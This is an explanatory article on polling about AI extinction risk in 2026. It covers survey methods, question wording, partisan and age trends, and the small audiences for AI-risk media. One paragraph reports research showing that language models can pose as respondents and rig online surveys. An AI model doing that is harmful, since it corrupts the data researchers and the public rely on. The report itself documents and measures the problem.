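# Public Concern About AI Risk and the Audience for Media About It

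## What polls and audience figures measure

Opinion polls find that most Americans worry about artificial intelligence, and many of them worry that it could end humanity. Most of the videos, podcasts and books about that danger have small audiences. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Doom Debates, a podcast and YouTube show about the same danger, gets a little over 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing a month, according to its host, Liron Shapira, in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*

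These numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things. Quinnipiac's 73% is a share of people who each answered one question, asked by an interviewer who had just named the danger. Shapira's figure is total hours watched, which could come from 20,000 people watching for one hour each or 2,000 watching for ten. Most published polling is also American, while a YouTube channel can draw viewers from anywhere.

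### Existential risk and other worries about AI

An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Quinnipiac's question covers only extinction. X-risk media are videos, podcasts, books, films and newsletters mainly about existential risk from AI. Doom Debates is one example. The term excludes news programmes that only occasionally cover the subject.

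Most of the concerns about AI that people report to pollsters are about things other than extinction. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. That same month YouGov, a polling company, asked about the effects of technology in general and found that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 76% about government surveillance, and 41% that some technology would end the human race. The 41% is not a figure for AI alone, but extinction ranked below the other three concerns. A headline about Americans who fear AI may be based on any of these worries, and extinction is seldom the most common.

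Concern about people misusing AI is harder to separate from concern about extinction. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% may have had in mind misuse that could in principle cause extinction, such as designing a pandemic, or misuse that could not, such as bank fraud.

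### From worry to a regular audience

Concern here means how worried people tell pollsters they are. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* noted that a similar YouGov question was ambiguous, because respondents can take it to be about how likely the outcome is or how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully answer "very concerned" because of how bad extinction would be.

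A poll measures what chance people give the event only if it asks how likely they think it is. Lakshya Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Differences in wording and population may explain part of the gap between this figure and 73%, but some gap is to be expected, since people can worry about things they think improbable.

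It is easy to report concern about a risk as belief in it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Max Roser, 2026), a careful review of five American surveys, describes Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. That description is accurate if any chance above zero counts as a risk, but it doesn't show how large a risk those people see.

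Salience is how high an issue ranks for a person against the other issues they care about, and pollsters usually measure it by making people choose. For Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), commissioned by a news outlet, 1,004 likely voters picked "the biggest issue facing the country today" from sixteen options in shuffled order, then picked a second from the rest. Unlike people answering a question about concern, voters who picked AI had to use a choice they could have given to prices or health care. Only 6% of Jain's respondents put AI among their top two issues.

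Polls can measure all of that, but YouTube also records what people watch. Its count of new viewers, people watching a channel for the first time, measures willingness to watch something once. According to Google's *Understand new, casual, & regular viewers*, the count also includes people who have deleted their watch history or stayed away for more than a year, so it somewhat overstates the number of newcomers. The closest metric for sustained interest is the count of regular viewers, who have watched at least one video a month for more than six months of the past year. Google tells channel owners that regular viewers commonly make up a very low share of the monthly audience, sometimes under 1%, especially on new channels and for trending videos. Subscriber counts are a poor substitute because people stay subscribed to channels they no longer watch.

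### How a pollster gets from a thousand people to a country

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from the population, so that they can estimate its error. Quinnipiac draws its samples by telephone. For a political survey in July 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, spread across the regions of the country. Its *Methodology* explains that generating numbers, instead of taking them from a directory, gives people with unlisted numbers a chance of selection. Live interviewers made at least three attempts to reach people. On landlines, they asked for the adult with the next birthday, to avoid overrepresenting whoever usually answers the phone. The final sample had 963 registered voters, 847 of them on mobile phones.

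Many other organisations use a standing panel. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research institute, recruits its panel by sending invitations by post to randomly selected home addresses, and only people who are invited can join. Members then answer surveys online from time to time.

Some people selected at random for a survey panel refuse to join, some drop out later and some skip a particular survey. The people who answer may differ from those who don't.

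Pollsters partly correct for this by weighting. If people under 30 make up a fifth of adults but only a tenth of the sample, each of their answers counts double. For a July 2026 survey on a panel of this kind, AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, weighted by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote. The method works only for traits on which the pollster has reliable population figures, and it can miss others. When Pew tested three probability panels, all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights accounted for voter registration and volunteering. People who join panels are unusually engaged citizens. If they have also heard more about AI than other people of the same age and education, weighting will not remove that difference.

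The margin of error is the range within which chance in the draw would normally keep the result: in 95 draws out of 100, the sample's figure would fall within that distance of the figure for the whole population. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and it is largest when p is one half. For the 1,320 adults in an AI survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, this comes to 2.7 percentage points. Weighting widens it, because some people's answers now count for more than others'. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, and the margin grows by its square root. Annenberg's design effect was 1.67, which turns 2.7 points into the published 3.48. In effect the 1,320 interviews carried as much information as about 790 unweighted ones.

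Quinnipiac usually interviews more than 1,000 people, so with a similar design effect its 73% has a margin of error of at most about four points. Sampling error could not plausibly have turned a minority into a majority. Subgroup figures are much less precise, because a group a quarter the size of the sample has twice the margin.

Some published margins of error leave out the design effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives ±2.2 points for 2,000 adults, and Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives ±2.19. Both figures match the formula for a simple random sample of 2,000, though both surveys used weights. Even a correctly calculated margin doesn't account for errors from leading questions or insincere answers.

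### Opt-in panels and the Holocaust question

An opt-in panel is a pool of survey takers who signed up themselves, often through an advertisement or a website that offers rewards. Many online polls use these panels. Nobody knows what chance each person had of joining the pool, so the formula for the margin of error has no firm basis in these polls.

Roser left opt-in polls out of the review and gave one example to explain why. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes the international news coverage that followed. Pew then asked 5,140 adults on its random panel the same question, in the same words and format. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3%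 of every age group agreed, including those under 30.

Pew attributes the Holocaust result to "bogus respondents", who click through a survey for the reward, tend to answer yes, and often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. If the true figure for the Holocaust question is 3%, and about one in six of the "young" respondents agreed with whatever they saw, the poll would show roughly 20%. One in six is a realistic proportion. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, which tested six samples in 2021, found that 15% of opt-in respondents aged 18 to 29 answered yes to at least ten of sixteen varied questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels.

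Respondents who habitually answer yes distort estimates of common opinions less than estimates of rare ones. Pew found that they made up 8% of opt-in respondents of all ages. If 8% of a sample says yes to everything, a true 70% comes out as about 72%, while a true 5% comes out as nearly 13%. An opt-in poll can therefore be a tolerable guide to whether most people worry about AI, but a bad guide to the size of the small minority who think extinction is almost certain. Opt-in polls also have other sources of error. Across 28 measures that Pew could check against official data, the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the random panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of measures, the average errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points.

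Some opt-in polls are still worth reading, mainly for trends. If a pollster asks the same question of the same kind of panel each year, and the panel overstates worry by five points each time, the error drops out when one year is subtracted from another. Few organisations have asked about AI for long, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* names two recurring YouGov surveys as among the few sources that allow comparison over time. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. These levels could be off by several points, but a constant bias in the panel would not produce a 19-point rise in one group and almost no change in the other.

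The bias has to stay constant, however, and AI may now be changing it. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) describes the political scientist's research showing that language models can rig online surveys. How often this happens seems to depend on which company supplies the responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), researchers used detection software to check about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and it flagged fewer than 1% as probably containing machine-written text. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. Prolific, a survey research company, paid for the study and built the software.

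### Who pays for AI polls

News organisations commission many of the best-known polls. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* are both from autumn 2026. Research centres and universities, including Pew, Annenberg and Quinnipiac, run others. Polls also come from groups that want a particular policy: the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI; Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group; and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which argues for regulation.

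None of these sponsors is disinterested. A news organisation gains from a startling number, and *The Economist* called its own Holocaust finding "alarming reading". Quinnipiac University pays for all its polls itself and runs them from its marketing and communications office. The type of sponsor also doesn't determine how good the sample is. ABC's poll used a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits at random, while *The Economist* used an opt-in panel. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) uses web panels, but its weights take account of whether respondents passed attention checks. It also reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, wider than the 3.1 points given by the formula for a simple random sample.

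The sponsor has the most influence when choosing the questions, their wording and order, and which answers to publicise. Demand Progress asked whether AI could "be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave examples including nuclear and biological weapons and blackmail. Of the adults surveyed, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Someone who thought such uses were possible but very unlikely could honestly have said yes, and so could someone worried only about blackmail. The 63% therefore doesn't measure the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe, and readers can tell this only because Demand Progress published the full question.

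## Finding how many people are worried

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has hardly changed since 2023. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked its random panel every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021.

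Nearly all the rise came in one year, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known. The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has since been 51%, 50% and 52%. Differences of a point or two between surveys of this size could easily be chance. The excited share halved over the whole period, from 18% to 9%.

Pew's 52% leaves out the 37% who said they were equally concerned and excited, and who are therefore also worried. Including them, 89% of Americans are at least as concerned about AI as they are excited. But the question is about daily life, and someone thinking only of fake photographs can truthfully answer "more concerned", so although it measures the general mood well, it is a poor guide to how many people fear extinction.

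### Concern by age

Behind the steady total, some age groups moved in opposite directions. These are the percentages in each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

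Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points in two years, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 points since 2023. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise among the under-30s. Even if only 500 of them took part each time, and weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Annenberg's survey, the margin of error would be just under six points for each year and about eight points for the change between years.

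Gallup (2026) found a similar change in its annual survey with Bentley University. Americans' attitudes to AI had improved for two years but cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults.

Lack of experience with AI doesn't explain young people's worry. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, people under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Yet the under-30s were the most pessimistic: 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August half of Americans and 48% of daily AI users described themselves as worried about AI.

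Concern about jobs may be part of the reason. Between 2024 and June 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

Which age group looks most worried depends on the question. In February, young people were gloomier about AI's effect on society, but in June, people over 65 were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59%. Some older people may dislike having AI in their own lives without expecting it to do lasting harm to society.

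### The warnings of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI as a danger to humanity in September 2026, when the subject was already in the news. In the second week of the month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

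The news outlet Politico was among the first to poll the public. Its pollster, Public First, interviewed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after *The New York Times* covered Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". Another 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

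Landymore's headline described this as a majority who are "terrified", but Public First had asked people to judge the size of a risk, and someone can call a risk moderate and feel quite calm about it. The 17% may also be too high, because careless respondents in online surveys inflate small groups more than large ones. The poll's published margin of error, 2.2 points, doesn't account for weighting.

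About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

CBS News published a poll on 18 September in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring.

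The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September had the most detailed questions. The 73% who were concerned about human survival included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 38% is close to the 37% in Politico's poll who saw at least a significant risk. Two pollsters using different questions and methods found that more than a third of adults took the danger very seriously in September, and the rest of each headline figure came from people who chose a milder answer.

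Even after weeks of news about AI systems acting on their own, more people worried about human misuse than about autonomous agents, by 52% to 33%. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.

Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of two other options or gave no answer.

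Politico's poll found more support for halting, with 48% in favour and 31% preferring to continue. The two results are compatible because Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, so people who wanted a slower pace had to pick whichever seemed closer. Quinnipiac included slowing down as a separate option, and it was the most popular of the four. CBS's finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it fits Quinnipiac's result better than Politico's.

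In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of respondents thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. That is easy to agree with, so the questions that included a trade-off are more informative. When asked about making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% were in favour and 9% against. When respondents had to choose, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Few Americans seem to expect companies to put safety first voluntarily, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

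AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its random panel from 24 to 28 September and published the results in October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, so the result on human control may not show a widespread fear of losing it.

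### How much concern has risen

A poll taken just after a burst of warnings can't show on its own whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. That requires an earlier poll by the same pollster with identical wording, because a small change in the question or the answer options can shift the result more than a year of news does.

Looser comparisons can suggest trends that the evidence doesn't support, as polls on the speed of AI show. Pew found in February 2026 that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. An *Economist*/YouGov poll put the figure at 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. These figures seem to show a rise followed by a fall. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost all of AP-NORC's gave an opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure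 to 75%, and the share then appears to fall sharply between February and September.

The public wanted slower AI development before the September warnings. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a slower pace, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development.

Several pollsters have asked questions again with the same wording. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published trends from April 2025 to March 2026 on education and regulation. It has also asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% answered "more harm" in March, up 11 points from a year earlier.

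| Question and pollster | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
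| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |

Most of these increases happened before September. The question about daily life is especially useful because Quinnipiac asked it both before and after the warnings, and the answers barely changed. Americans had already turned against AI in 2025 and early 2026 over issues like jobs and schools, and two or three weeks of alarming news about human survival did not visibly change their opinion.

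Surveys suggest that fear of extinction from AI fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The best evidence comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, 43% of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, which appears to have used the same question.

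So concern about extinction probably fell for a year and a half while general attitudes toward AI stayed negative. The first of those readings came less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its widely covered open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems, so the later decline may have been a return to normal.

Concern has since recovered, but only among liberals, for whom YouGov found a 19-point rise between 2023 and September 2026. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, that rise alone would add almost five points to the national figure. The increase since the end of 2024 could be larger, because concern fell after 2023.

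It is too early to say whether September's level of concern will last, because all the autumn polls described here finished their interviews by the end of that month. The rise in general concern that Pew measured in 2023 has lasted for three years, but concern about extinction in the YouGov series faded after the publicity of spring 2023. Repeating Quinnipiac's survival question in a quieter month would provide better evidence than anything published so far.

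### Democrats and Republicans

Opinion about AI was not clearly partisan until recently. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. In a Rutgers University survey in late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

By September 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every question, but the size of the gap varied widely. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious in an *Economist*/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The gap was narrower on the risk of AI destroying humanity. In Politico's poll, 70% of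 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of this. The 17% who thought it almost certain were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

Voters differed more on whether to pause AI development. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

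Some of this probably reflects views of the president. Pew asked in 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or none. By 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. People seem to trust a regulator more when their own party runs it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats also lost some confidence in AI companies over the same period. In 2024, about 60% of each party distrusted those companies, and by 2026 it was 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

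Despite these gaps, most of the worried answers had majorities in both parties. Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

### Extinction in a list of harms

When people consider several harms at once, extinction usually ranks low. In YouGov's March 2026 survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, including 14% who were very concerned, while 45% were not very or not at all concerned. Roughly twice as many people worried about misinformation or privacy as about extinction, and 79% were concerned about children's development.

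People who had worked in the technology industry answered much like everyone else, with 43% concerned and 51% not. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, 46% to 37%.

Several differences between the polls could contribute to the wide gap between that 41% and Quinnipiac's 73%. YouGov asked about technology in general, online in March, while Quinnipiac asked about AI, by telephone in September. Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, is also easier to agree with than a worry that a technology *will* end the human race. Undecided people explain only a little of the gap. About 14% of YouGov's respondents took neither side, compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's, and removing them would raise YouGov's figure only to 48%.

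In an October 2025 study, reported by Travis M. for the behavioural science website Clearer Thinking, Americans rated 16 concerns about AI. They were least concerned that AI systems might themselves suffer. A statistical model based on people's characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in how worried they were. Being a woman and being spiritual each predicted slightly more concern, and political alignment had no significant effect on total concern. If that still holds, a channel looking for worried people would learn little from their age or sex. The political result may already be out of date, given how far liberals and conservatives had diverged by the following September.

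People who place a danger low in a list may still believe it is real. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, said that people relate to it, and added that he had no way to control where AI ends up. If a pollster had asked Theusch about human survival, he might well have said he was concerned, though his first thought was of his job. Far fewer people rank AI above issues such as prices or health care than say they are concerned about it.

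### Outside the United States

The September warnings also reached Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published the same week as some of them, reported growing worry there too.

Concern is lower in most other countries than in the United States. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The United States and Italy were highest, at 50%, and South Korea was lowest, at 16%. The question was about AI in daily life, so these results don't show how fear of extinction varies between countries.

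## Checking how the wording changes the answer

Questions about whether AI could wipe out humanity have produced results from 4% to 73%. Results can differ widely even within one country and one month. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, while Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war. Both polls can be right, because a person can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely.

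Survey results differ most when people are asked for different things, such as a feeling, a probability or a ranking. In the few experiments that tested it, rewording a question without changing the kind of answer requested had much less effect.

Two separate polls usually differ in sample and date as well as wording, so a gap between their results is weak evidence about the effect of wording. A split-sample experiment gives stronger evidence. The pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so any difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the version. Sometimes a pollster asks the same people two questions, which removes differences between samples, but the earlier question can influence answers to the later one.

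### Twelve questions about extinction

Most polls on extinction use prompted questions, which name the danger. Two organisations have used unprompted questions, which let people list dangers in their own words. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, has surveyed Americans, and Rethink Priorities has surveyed Britons. The closest recent match to YouGov's 2023 prompted question is its own repeat in spring 2026, which found 45% concerned (YouGov, 2026).

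Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Question | Answer format | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Four levels of concern | US adults, random telephone sample, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How large is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (Politico, reported by The Express Tribune) | Levels of risk, up to "almost certain" | 2,064 US adults, online, September 2026 | 63% at least a moderate risk |
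| Should reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war? (Rethink Priorities) | Agree or disagree, with a neutral option | 2,407 US adults, opt-in, June 2023 | 59% agreed |
| How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? (YouGov) | Four levels of concern, or not sure | 1,099 US adult citizens, opt-in, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
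| How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? (YouGov) | Levels of concern | 2,177 US adult citizens, opt-in, 18 February to 1 March 2026 | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to drive humanity extinct? (Jain) | Likelihood | 3,008 US registered voters, 2026 | 27% likely |
| List three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" (Existential Risk Observatory) | Own words | 300 US adults, opt-in, latest of four surveys | 24% named AI |
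| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Levels of likelihood | 2,444 US adults, opt-in, April 2023 | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Which causes of extinction are most likely? (YouGov, reported by Rethink Priorities) | Up to three from a list | British adults, 2023 | 17% picked AI or robots |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? (Rethink Priorities) | Levels of likelihood | 2,444 US adults, opt-in, April 2023 | 9% moderately likely or more |
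| List three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years (Rethink Priorities) | Own words | 1,452 British adults, opt-in, July to August 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Which cause of extinction is most likely? (Rethink Priorities) | One from a list | 2,444 US adults, opt-in, April 2023 | 4% picked AI |

The highest figures come from questions that name AI and let people express concern without making a trade-off. Figures are lower when people have to estimate a likelihood, and lowest when they have to compare AI with other causes of extinction.

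### "Could" and "will"

Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten," got 73%, while YouGov's, "will cause the end," got 45%. One reason may be that someone who thinks AI probably won't destroy humanity can still agree that it could.

Part of the 28-point gap comes from undecided people. In YouGov's online survey, 18% said they were not sure, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's telephone respondents gave no answer. Excluding these people, the figures are 55% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac.

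Timing explains some of the remaining gap, since Quinnipiac polled after the warnings of September 2026 and YouGov's figure is from the spring. But YouGov asked again in September, and even among liberals, whose concern had risen sharply, the figure was 61%, 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults. The question's verb and the presence of a live interviewer are both plausible reasons for the difference. To separate their effects, a pollster would have to give the two wordings to random halves of one sample.

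### Concern and likelihood

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely each of nine possible causes was to end humanity, and how concerned they were about each. The clearest example of the wording mattering was an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. Presumably some religious people expect such an end and don't dread it.

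For AI, the two figures were almost the same, at 44% likely and 46% concerned. Similar totals don't show that the same people gave both answers, so they aren't enough to conclude that the two questions measure the same thing for AI.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" can mean how anxious people feel about extinction, as well as how likely they think it is or how bad they think it would be. It therefore asked separately how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. This question covered every kind of harm, so the share who often worried about extinction in particular was probably smaller.

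People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more, and this expectation was more closely linked to daily worry than was the belief that AI might cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than to imagine human extinction. They may also think more about their jobs because they feel they can do something about them.

A single question about concern can mix judgements of likelihood and severity, and asking about the two separately avoids much of the confusion. A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reported in GovAI's *Appendix B*, did this for a range of global risks over the following ten years. About as many people expected severe or catastrophic damage from weapons of mass destruction (69%) as from major natural disasters (64%), but 63% put the chance of the natural disasters at 60%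 or more, compared with 33% for the weapons. For harmful consequences of AI, 35% expected severe or catastrophic damage and 28% put the chance at 60% or more.

### Deadlines

When Rethink Priorities asked the same people about two periods, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years. A YouGov poll that month set no deadline, and 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking about the very distant future, but the missing deadline can't explain the whole difference because the two pollsters also used different scales and panels.

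The time frame in the question matters just as much when polls ask about extinction from any cause. In YouGov's poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, and 51% thought so within the next thousand years. People who expect the danger only in some later century can call extinction likely but have little reason to follow news about it now.

### Middle answers

When a question has a middle option, many people take it. The five American surveys Roser reviewed, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, show how much this can change the results. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer, but Quinnipiac's March 2026 question, on whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, had no middle option.

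Pew and Quinnipiac found similar shares of negative answers, 52% and 55%, but their shares of positive answers were 9% and 34%. Gallup, which like Pew offered a middle option, also found 9% positive. A middle option seems to attract mainly people who would otherwise give a mildly positive answer, although the gap may also reflect that being excited about AI is a stronger claim than expecting it to do more good than harm.

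Depending on the survey, negative views outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one or by only about three to two. Roser concluded that the wording matters but that every survey found more negative views than positive ones.

Two polls from 2023 disagreed on whether more people expected good or harm from AI. Monmouth University's January poll found that 9% expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Rethink Priorities compared this with its own April poll, which offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so. In that poll, 48% were on the side of good, 31% were on the side of harm and only 19% were in the middle.

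The extra options can't explain the whole reversal, since the share expecting harm fell by ten points. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of frightening machines. Rethink Priorities could not identify the cause. Its sample came from Prolific, whose members are paid to do online studies and may be more comfortable with technology than most people. Roser's five surveys agree partly because they all used random samples, and partly because Americans have become more negative about AI since then.

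A risk scale can also have a middle option. In Politico's poll it was "moderate", between "significant" and "very small", and 26% chose it, more than any other answer that expressed worry. Respondents who had never thought about the subject could have found it a comfortable choice, but news reports counted everyone who chose it as seeing a danger.

### Agreeing that extinction should be a priority

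In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed it. Within days, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with it and adjusted the results to match the US population. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

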